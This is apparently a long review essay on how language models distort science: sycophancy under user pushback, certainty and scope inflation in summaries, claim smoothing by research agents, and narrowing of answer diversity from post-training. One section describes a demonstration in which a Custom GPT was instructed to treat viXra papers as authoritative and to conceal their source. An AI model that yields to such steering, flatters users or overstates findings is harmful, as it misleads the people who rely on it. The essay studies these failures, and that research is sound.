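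Cheon's longer conversations support this explanation and show changes that a single-question test would have missed. Over five turns of growing scepticism, Llama's statements of fact weakened by 0.38 points, while its corrections of myths strengthened by 0.50. These changes largely cancelled out, so its average score moved only from 2.63 to 2.54. Qwen's answers weakened the most overall, while Mistral, which had hardly reacted to a single sceptical question, became more assertive.

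Unlike a bare opinion such as "I think this is overblown", a convincing but fictitious finding gives a model a reason to change its answer, and a model without access to the literature may have no way to check it. Partly accepting such a claim could therefore reflect poor judgement of evidence as well as a tendency to agree with the user.

The studies also measure different things. Kitson's figure of eight out of ten counts the models that changed their responses, but does not measure how often each one did so. If a model has only a 10% chance of changing its response to any one question, the chance that it does so at least once over 20 independent questions is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If one change were enough to count, most such models would be counted as changing their responses, even though they kept them nine times out of ten. Cheon's averages, by contrast, can hide a few complete reversals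 among many steady answers.

Finally, Cheon tested three small models from 2024, while UNESCO tested leading ones. *EcoEval*, by Lechtenboerger, Pataranutaporn and Maes, compared eight commercial models on climate questions and found that they varied substantially in sycophancy. Giving both Cheon's and UNESCO's models the same questions and objections would show how much of the disagreement is due to the models and how much to the tests.

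### Ten fringe papers

People can also deliberately push a model away from mainstream science. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, call this "malignment" and show how easy it is. They used Custom GPTs, a ChatGPT feature that lets anyone attach documents and instructions to a standard model. Two physicists chose ten papers on each of two topics from viXra, a website for alternative views whose name imitates that of the preprint server arXiv. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic. The instructions told the model to treat these papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to reveal their source.

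One topic was the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetic forces. Physicists can measure it but do not know whether a deeper law explains its value. The altered model said that one does. Two experts scored the answers out of ten and gave most of the altered model's answers on this topic zero, while the ordinary GPT-5.1 received between 6 and 10. The same method also led the model to reject a settled finding, as it denied that gravitational waves, which physicists have detected directly, are ripples in spacetime.

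Collins and colleagues describe their work as a demonstration. It shows what a model will do under explicit instructions, but does not measure how often models drift towards fringe science unprompted. Still, the method is similar to the one that worked well for cuprates, because in both cases someone chose a set of papers and the system based its answers on them. NotebookLM's library came from review articles that leading specialists had recommended, and the altered GPT's came from viXra. The answers therefore depend on the judgement of whoever chose the papers, and a reader who cannot see the selection has no easy way to assess that judgement.

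### Why one rule does not suit every question

A developer worried about narrowing might tell a model to always present several views, while one worried about false balance might tell it to always state the leading view. The table applies both rules to the earlier 60/30/10 dispute and to a settled question on which experts divide 97 to 3, and shows how much of the total weight each rule puts on the wrong answers.

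| Rule | Contested question (60/30/10) | Settled question (97/3) |
|---|---|---|
| State only the leading answer | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Give every answer equal weight | 0.27 | 0.47 |

Equal weighting slightly reduces the error on the contested question but greatly increases it on the settled one. For a model asked only these two questions, it would reduce the average error only if more than about three quarters of users asked the contested one. A faithful answer would have zero error on both, but producing it requires accurate information about the state of the evidence.

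NotebookLM's instruction to include major perspectives probably helped it earn the highest marks for balance, but may also have led it to present discarded s-wave evidence. Without the instruction, it might have avoided that mistake but left out theories that physicists still take seriously.

Training models to keep their answers when users disagree carries a similar risk. A doctor who objected to Palmer's staining method in 1955 would have been right to challenge the accepted view of ulcers, but a model trained never to change its answer would have rejected the objection. If the model always deferred to users instead, it would also accept an invented finding about carbon dioxide.

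A better model would change its answer only when the objection contained good evidence. The UNESCO study tested a related skill by giving 33 models new information and asking whether it supported or contradicted established findings. Kitson reports that even the strongest were right only 75% of the time on average.

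## Summaries and paraphrases: how "may" becomes "is"

Judging whether new information supports an established finding takes expertise. Summarising a paper should take less, because the paper already states its findings, who was studied and how certain the results are. But a summary can easily lose the last two details, and people who read only the summary won't know that the paper included them.

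*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wuehrl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways a report can differ from the paper it covers. The report may present a correlation as a cause or adopt a sensational tone. It may make a finding more general, as when a result about older people with type 2 diabetes becomes one about everyone with diabetes. It may also make a finding more certain, as when "possibly associated with" becomes "associated with".

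Researchers have tested whether language models change how general or how certain a claim is when they summarize or paraphrase it. These tests assess wording, not calibration, so a paraphrase that turns "may" into "is" counts as a change even if the claim later proves true.

### From "reduced" to "reduces"

For *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most came from 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. Another 600 came from 100 full medical articles.

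Two experts classified the texts by hand, looking for three kinds of broad conclusion. The first is a generic, a statement about a whole category without a number or a qualifier like "some", such as "parental warmth is protective". The second is a result stated in the present tense, which suggests that what happened in one sample holds in general. The third is a recommendation to act. A third expert, who did not know where each text came from, checked 100 of them and mostly agreed with the classifications.

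Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's summaries did.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
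| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |

Peters and Chin-Yee report overgeneralisation rates of 26 to 73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, after subtracting the 20 generalised conclusions already in the abstracts. The Claude models and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Models rarely narrowed a conclusion. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 conclusions and narrowed three.

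The paper also describes Llama 3.3's summaries as 39 times as likely as the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The share of texts with a broad conclusion was 20% for the abstracts and 89% for the summaries, or about four and a half times as high.

For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which publishes short summaries of medical research written by experts for other doctors. The human summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human summaries. If 30% of the human summaries contained one, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would.

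Instructing models not to "introduce any inaccuracies" nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, and only Claude's summaries improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have encouraged it, much as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, though they did not test this. The instruction also did not define a change of tense or scope as an inaccuracy.

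### Are abstracts the right yardstick?

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, accepts the counts but disputes what they mean. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, and *Journal Watch* is a specialised service for clinicians. Scientists routinely draw broader conclusions in their discussion sections, and readers expect a summary to include some interpretation. Grawitch concludes that the study measures how closely summaries follow a text, not whether they misrepresent the evidence.

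The study's figures support part of this objection. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already contained a broad conclusion. When the four older models summarised those abstracts, between 83 and 91 of each model's summaries contained one. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from the medical journals, where authors commonly report results in the past tense. The newer models summarised only medical texts, so their high rates may not apply to other fields.

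The measure also depends heavily on tense, because a generic is by definition in the present tense. In Peters and Chin-Yee's detailed counts for the older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries in every condition equals the number that switched from past to present tense. Many readers of "surgery was associated with a lower incidence of cancer" would make that switch themselves.

Other changes are harder to defend. One trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two specified weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. Llama 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and left out the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period. Readers know that a generalisation in a paper's discussion section is the scientists' own judgement, but in a model's summary they cannot tell whether a broad claim came from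 the scientists or from the model. The *Journal Watch* authors also had to make findings useful to readers, and they did so without broadening them much.

Grawitch is right that the rates count how often limits were lost, and that the study cannot show how many of the broader claims were unjustified. But a summary of one paper should keep those limits, because readers need them to judge how far the result extends. Grawitch also tried the study's prompts on two later models, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably see the same changes, though this informal test used only one paper.

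### How people and models read an unqualified claim

The effect of changing "reduced" to "reduces" depends partly on how readers interpret it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, most of them in those two fields. Each person saw six conclusions as generics, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", six in the past tense, and six with "might" or "the study suggests". They rated each conclusion on five-point scales, including how widely it applied and how credible it was. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

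Across people and models together, wording had a modest effect on ratings of how widely a finding applied. The past tense lowered the ratings by 0.36 points and hedging by 0.30.

Experts read the generics more narrowly than laypeople did, by 0.32 points for psychologists and 0.48 for biomedical researchers. So a scientist who writes "statins reduce" may mean something narrower than the public understands, even when no model rewords the claim. The models rated the generics even more broadly than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by 0.25 points and DeepSeek by 0.53. Both also rated them more credible than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by a full point.

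Putting a claim in the past tense also lowered the models' ratings less than laypeople's, by 0.20 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.28 for DeepSeek. This may help explain why models swap one tense for the other in summaries, but questionnaire answers cannot establish that.

The researchers then asked which wording would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Among people who chose one, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and only 6% preferred the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its runs, and one explanation it gave was that hedging could "dilute the message". DeepSeek chose the generic in only 4% of its runs.

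Higher ratings from a model are not always mistakes. DeepSeek often cited related findings, and there is far more evidence about statins than any one trial provides. But a summary that draws on that wider evidence should make this clear, or readers will think all of it comes from a single paper.

### Measuring a change in certainty

A summary can keep a finding's scope but drop its hedges. Belem and colleagues measured how often this happens when a model is asked to preserve a sentence's meaning.

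The researchers first tried scoring the certainty of each text separately, but existing scoring programs were too coarse. One gave 0.997 out of 1 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. So the researchers gave the original and rewritten texts, unlabeled, to a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, which picked the one that stated the main finding more confidently and rated the difference as clear or slight. They then repeated the comparison with the order reversed, and counted the pair as a tie if the two orders gave opposite results. Certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which the rewritten text was judged either more or less certain than the original.

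To check this judge, the researchers recruited people to compare 240 of the pairs, 20 per person, and kept the answers of the 129 who passed quality checks. Agreement among these annotators was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 mini matched the consensus somewhat better than a typical annotator did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34, so it is a reasonable substitute for a human annotator on this task.

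The judge also sometimes reports a change in certainty where there is none. An early version correctly identified 99 of 100 sentences that the researchers had made less certain and 91 of 100 that they had made more certain. But among 100 rewrites meant to keep the certainty the same, it reported a change in 13, and in another 25 its answer depended on the order of the texts. So a distortion rate of 10 or 15% could be largely noise, though most of the rates for scientific findings were far higher.

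### What five models did to 1,197 sentences

Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences expressed uncertainty. The models paraphrased each finding and also rewrote it as a *New York Times* journalist might. They paraphrased each X-ray sentence and also simplified it for patients. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty. The last two show the ratio of rewrites that raised certainty to rewrites that lowered it.

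| Model | Science paraphrase | Science news | X-ray paraphrase | X-ray simplified | Raised per lowered, science | Raised per lowered, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
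| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One paper proposed that the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest the first time, and Gemini's paraphrase changed this to "is". The two exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama, which raised and lowered certainty about equally often on science sentences. On X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

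Some of this increase in certainty could occur even if models had no preference for confident language, because a heavily hedged sentence has more room to become more certain than less. The researchers therefore compared the least certain quarter of findings with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the least certain findings, and the models lowered the certainty of 20 to 50% of the most certain ones. So rewriting moved findings at both extremes towards the middle, but it did this more often to the least certain ones.

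Shortening also explains part of the increase in certainty, because hedges take up words. But several models still raised certainty in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length. Whether a model supported or opposed a claim when asked directly had no meaningful correlation with how it changed the wording, so the models were not simply strengthening claims they agreed with.

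Most of the changes were small. If only clear differences count, the rate for news rewrites falls from 44–75% to 4–16%, though four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. An older scoring program also found fewer changes, in 25–36% of the science paraphrases. Belem and colleagues have good evidence that the wording shifts, usually towards greater certainty. How often the shift is large enough to mislead someone depends on where one sets the threshold.

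When the models paraphrased and summarised 500 whole abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims that appeared in both versions, a smaller share than for single sentences. But with abstracts, all five models raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The researchers have not checked this version of the measure against human judgements.

### Larger models and repeated paraphrases

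Larger models did not solve the problem. On the news task, distortion fell from 75% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56% with the much larger Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 70% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 was no better than its smallest version, at 46% against 44%, but unlike the smaller model, it lowered certainty more often (31% of rewrites) than it raised it (15%). On X-ray paraphrases, larger models were not consistently better. The lowest rate there was 11%, for GPT-5.4 mini, and the judge's own errors might account for all of it.

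A text may also pass through a model more than once, for example when someone summarises a summary. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions, and compared each version with the original. For scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first version, but for X-ray sentences, certainty kept rising. Claude Haiku had raised it in 20% of these sentences after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. The share of sentences that became less certain hardly changed for any model.

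In one case, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Each change is small, but the last version states as fact what the radiologist only suspected. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per hundred words as the scientific findings, so they may have had more hedging to lose.

### People exaggerate too

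Science reporting was unreliable long before language models. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. According to the team's later replication, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, a third or more of the press releases gave stronger advice than the paper, made a stronger causal claim or went further in applying animal research to humans. News stories tended to repeat these exaggerations. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) point out that the scientists shared the responsibility, since they approve such press releases.

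From this and similar work, Belem and colleagues estimate that people inflate about 30% of findings on the way to the media. The closest figure for models is the share of news rewrites that became more certain, which was about 50% for Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite, 32% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% for GPT-5.4. By this measure, some models do worse than people and some do better, but the comparison is loose because the studies of press releases counted different kinds of exaggeration.

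Belem and colleagues also applied their measure to news sentences about the same 397 findings. Only 23.9% differed in certainty from the paper, compared with 44 to 75% for the five models. As they say, this was not a controlled comparison. The journalists had other aims and could use the rest of the paper, while the models saw one sentence. The choice of sentences may also have favoured the journalists, because the researchers used only findings whose news version closely matched the paper. This probably excluded some of the worst human distortions, whereas every model rewrite counted. A fair test would give people and models the same sentences and instructions.

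Human exaggeration can also decline. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that press releases made fewer unjustified causal claims after researchers drew attention to the problem.

### Asking a model to keep the hedges

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what to preserve. In their prompts for scientific findings, Belem and colleagues also told the models to preserve the meaning, make nothing up, and keep the original degree of certainty. Together, these instructions reduced average distortion across the five models from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

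The instruction about certainty mainly changed the direction of the errors, so that the models lowered certainty about as often as they raised it. That would help someone averaging over hundreds of summaries, but not someone who reads a single summary that overstates certainty.

Even so, this worked better than the general request for accuracy that made Peters and Chin-Yee's summaries worse. That may be because it named the property to preserve, but the two studies also used different models.

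Two studies report conflicting results on temperature. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with 0.7, and they recommend a low setting for important work. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 increased certainty distortion, mostly by making claims more certain. A low temperature might preserve a claim's scope but remove its hedges, though nobody has tested both effects on the same texts.

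### Reports that draw on many papers

Researchers increasingly ask AI agents to report on a whole literature rather than summarize one paper. The agent searches the web, chooses its sources and combines them. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied what they call smoothing, when a report's conclusion has support from some of its sources but is stronger or broader than the sources as a whole justify.

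The first step in measuring smoothing is to extract a report's main conclusions. One AI agent then searches all the cited documents for passages that support each conclusion, and another searches for passages that limit or contradict it. A language model compares the conclusion with both sets of passages and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading.

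On one set of research questions, 27% of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached that level, as did 29% from the related model Luna. The figures were 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. One of the worst examples was the claim that a method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training a model on data that differ between institutions, when the cited papers showed only that the method reduces the problem.

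The exact percentages are uncertain. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions and gave the same score to 58%. One of them confirmed only 62% of the cases the model had marked as materially smoothed.

The agents often had not read the papers they cited. Luna opened 19% of them and Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, both relied on excerpts from the search results, so they could miss qualifications in the body of a paper. The researchers therefore had each model write its reports again with the full text of the cited documents, with instructions to match each claim to the strength of the evidence, or with both. The table gives the percentage of conclusions that were still materially smoothed.

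| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29 | 61 |
| Instructions only | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents only | 23 | 51 |
| Both | 12 | 25 |

Each change alone had a limited effect, but together they removed more than half of the smoothing. The new reports were 30 to 40% longer, and most kept the same central message and restored its limits.

Some conclusions also regained alternatives that the original report had excluded. One question was how an AI system can learn new tasks without losing old knowledge. The original report said that protection for old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although its sources included evidence that freezing parts of a network works. When given the documents and the instructions, the model listed freezing, masking, separate structures and soft constraints as possible methods, and cited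 sources for them.

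## Models compared with a web search: how many different claims come back

Restoring the missing methods helps the readers of that one report. But whether an alternative remains known also depends on the answers other people get when they ask about the same subject. If a thousand answers repeat the same few claims, rarer claims may reach nobody, even if every answer is accurate. Some researchers have therefore begun to count how many different claims appear across very large numbers of answers.

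### Seventy million claims

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a revision of their paper on knowledge collapse, compares language models with a basic web search. The team, led from the University of Copenhagen, tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. The 155 topics ranged from democracy and nuclear weapons to public figures and historical events in 12 countries. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests per topic, such as "write me an essay about democracy". This produced 1.7 million answers.

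A language model split the answers into about 70 million single claims, and a program then grouped claims that meant the same thing. Two claims matched only if each implied the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "In 1989 the Berlin Wall came down" would match, but "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989" would match neither, because it adds a day and month. The researchers then calculated the effective number of claims for each system and topic, treating each group as one answer.

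A fair comparison also has to allow for claims that the sample missed. A thousand claims may include nearly everything a repetitive model would say on a topic but only a fraction of what a varied one would, which would make the two look more similar than they are. The researchers estimated each sample's completeness from the number of claims that appeared only once. If 200 of 1,000 claims appear only once, the sample covers roughly 80% of what the model tends to produce. The researchers then cut the samples down until all the models had the same coverage.

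For comparison, the researchers extracted claims from up to 40 pages that Google returned for each topic. The pages had an effective number of 3,110 claims on average, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied system. The search was therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 about 16% less varied than the search. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was usually less complete than the models' samples. The University of Copenhagen's news release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) incorrectly describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google.

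Most systems were much further behind. Without access to documents, the models had an effective number of about 940 claims. This rose to about 1,600 when they received passages from the top 20 search results (retrieval-augmented generation). Larger models produced less variety. Small models had about 219 more effective claims than medium-sized ones, and large models had about 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same material, but they did not test this.

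Newer models generally gave a wider variety of claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 improved most over their predecessors. This counts against the idea that models are becoming steadily narrower, at least for the topics in the study.

### Variety and quality

A web search can be more varied than a model and still be a worse guide to the evidence, because the count gives a false claim the same weight as a true one. Suppose a set of pages divides 60/30/10 between three plausible answers, and someone adds pages promoting an invented fourth answer until those pages make up a tenth of the total. The effective number of answers rises from 2.45 to 3.1, although readers are now worse informed. Wright and colleagues accept that diversity must be considered alongside accuracy and relevance.

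Much of the variety may also be detail. A page that gives the exact day of an event adds a claim, just as a page with a rival explanation does. A model that names both acid and bacteria as causes in every answer about ulcers could therefore score lower than a set of pages that give many dates and dosages but never mention bacteria. The topics were also mostly social and historical, so the study does not directly measure how models report an open scientific question.

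Few people read 40 pages on a topic, so the comparison is also between groups of readers. It shows that people who use the web have access to more material between them than people who use any one of these models. The models' omissions are not random, either. For five of the eight countries examined, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language. The reverse was not true for any country.

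### Do different models give the same answers?

Asking a second model is of little use to someone who distrusts the first if both give the same answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. Each model answered every request 50 times. The researchers measured the answers' similarity with embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers that a computer can compare. Texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

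In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced an identical motto for a social media page. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the answers appeared to form two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

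In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They looked instead at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how they identified different ideas, 20 to 32% of these pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8, compared with about 61% of pairs in the original study under a setting meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but it is far smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

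Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that the metaphors form just two clusters. In their own sample of 750 metaphors, 81% used the river and 14% the weaver, but there were also many rarer images. The river's prominence doesn't show that models are narrower than people, because writers have used the image since Heraclitus. Neither team measured how varied human answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them. The current version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes the unrelated pairs as only a reference for the scale.

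*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings by asking for a single word. It put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. The models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked simply to pick a word.

Parikh also compared the models with people. In 20 categories from earlier psychology studies, the most common answer accounted for an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. For 14 of these categories, Parikh counted one vote per model and found an effective number of 2.2 answers, against 8.9 for people. The tasks were not identical, because the people, American undergraduates from around 2004, were listing as many examples as they could. Still, the gap is large even though the students were not a very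 varied group.

The census also found that models in four of six major families became more alike with successive releases. This is consistent with the rise in variety that Wright and colleagues found, because a newer model can include more distinct claims across 200 essays and still choose oak whenever it has to name one tree.

Every model can name oak without losing accuracy, because any tree is a correct answer. For a scientific question, however, evidence should decide how often each answer appears. The census shows that models can converge strongly when nothing in the question favours one answer. It did not test whether they converge as strongly on one side of a live scientific dispute.

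### How reward training narrows answers

Part of the explanation lies in the mathematics of post-training. Developers often want a model to earn higher rewards without drifting too far from the original. They therefore maximise the average reward minus a penalty for changing the probabilities:

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, π(y) is the new one and R(y) is the reward. The second sum, called the KL divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of the solution. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so R(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives:

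new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the results still have to be rescaled to total 100%.

If a model gives answers A, B and C in the proportions 60/30/10, and raters score A just 0.1 points higher than the other two, then with β = 0.05 the weight of A relative to B and C is multiplied by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. The table shows how much the result depends on β.

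| Penalty strength β | A / B / C (%) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 60 / 30 / 10 | 2.45 |
| 0.2 | 71 / 22 / 7 | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 92 / 6 / 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9 / under 0.1 / under 0.1 | 1.0 |

The evidence for the three answers is the same in every row. A slight preference for A, perhaps because it is easier to explain, is enough to make the other two rare. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this outcome is the intended solution of the training problem. A better optimisation algorithm would only reach it more reliably.

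If all three answers earn the same reward, the formula leaves the 60/30/10 split alone. But human ratings may not treat equally good answers equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, where "typical" meant that a model without post-training gave it a higher probability. If the reward includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of the old probability, the formula becomes:

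new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

When α equals β, this squares the probabilities, so 60/30/10 becomes 78/20/2, and an answer that was already common gains simply because it was common. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect, but here the change is built into the model.

Training does not always reach the ideal solution, and this can make the narrowing worse. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model may be unable to reproduce the full spread of acceptable answers without sometimes giving an unacceptable one. If β is small, the model can then do better by repeating a single safe answer.

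### Before or during post-training?

Reward training cannot be the full explanation, because developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers and receives no reward. Parikh tested three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. The table shows how often each copy gave the most popular answer from the census of 105 models.

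| Model | Before post-training (%) | After example answers (%) | After preference training (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23 | 54 | 58 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25 | 37 | 43 | 42 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5 | 22 | 19 | 18 |

In all three models, variety fell most when they were trained on example answers. For the largest model, the variety of its own answers fell from the equivalent of about nine equally common words per category to two and a half. A model that imitates examples also learns how varied they are, so examples that vary little could produce this result without any preference for popular answers.

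Some of the increase is misleading, because a model that has only learned to continue text may not answer the question at all. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities that the models gave to about six popular answers in each category. Even before post-training, the models ranked the census favourite first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Training on example answers made the models give these favourites much more often. But not every favourite was already preferred before post-training. The original OLMo 3.1 32B never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after training on example answers, it picked the word 14% of the time, more often than any other.

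Other studies place the main loss at different stages of training. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that OLMo-2-7B's answers became less varied at every stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared versions of one model with different training histories. The version trained to reason at length lost most of its variety while learning from examples, and the ordinary assistant lost most of it in preference training. A third version, which went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning, kept 93% of its variety.

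The narrowing begins with a preference learned from ordinary text, and post-training strengthens it. Which stage narrows the answers more depends on the developer's examples and rewards. Some of the lost variety may not matter. In the same comparison, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the assistant's original variety on school mathematics problems, but a pupil may need only one reliable method.

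### Knowledge collapse

A narrow source does more damage when people stop using others. Andrew Peterson calls the result knowledge collapse in a 2025 paper that Wright and colleagues take as their starting point. In Peterson's account, people increasingly reach human knowledge through AI systems that present "a partial and increasingly narrow subset of views". The ideas left out may survive in archives, but fewer people encounter them or build on them.

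Knowledge collapse differs from model collapse, a technical fault in which a model gets worse as it trains repeatedly on its own output. Whatever the model loses in one round of training is missing from the next. The two could reinforce each other if AI-written pages fill the web and later models learn from them.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, simulated this loop with very small models. They divided a collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of the same model, so each copy learned from different passages. The copies then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among them again for further training. They repeated this cycle for ten rounds. The total amount of text stayed the same, so each of the 16 copies had a sixteenth of what the single model received.

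The researchers judged the models by perplexity, the exponential of the average training loss, on genuine Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next piece of text is as uncertain as picking from 20 equally likely options. The single model was best at first, because it had the most data, but it deteriorated quickly. The group of four did best on average over all ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly and improved over time. The single-model collapse was worse with larger models. Variety still helped when the researchers added 10% genuine text in each round.

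The simulation supports the idea that different models can correct one another's errors, but it is only distantly related to Peterson's concern. It includes no people, and perplexity measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia, not how many ideas remain in use. The models also differed because they learned from separate texts. Commercial models learn from much of the same web, so models from four companies may vary less than the four in the experiment.

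### Retrieval, second opinions and longer lists

Giving models documents is the remedy with the best direct evidence. In the study by Wright and colleagues, it raised the effective number of claims by about 70%, but that was still roughly half the number from the web search. The gain also depended on the documents. It was larger for topics from the United States than for those from many other countries, and across countries it correlated strongly (0.73) with the variety of the search results. The researchers warn that retrieving documents could stop helping if models come to write most of the pages.

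Asking several models helps less than it seems to. If three models each give A, B and C in the proportions 92/6/2, all three will name A about 77% of the time, even if their answers are otherwise independent. With the original 60/30/10 split, they would do so only 22% of the time. Three matching answers are weak confirmation because the models share the same skew. Even when a model avoids the most common answer, it tends to choose the same alternative as the others. In Parikh's census, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

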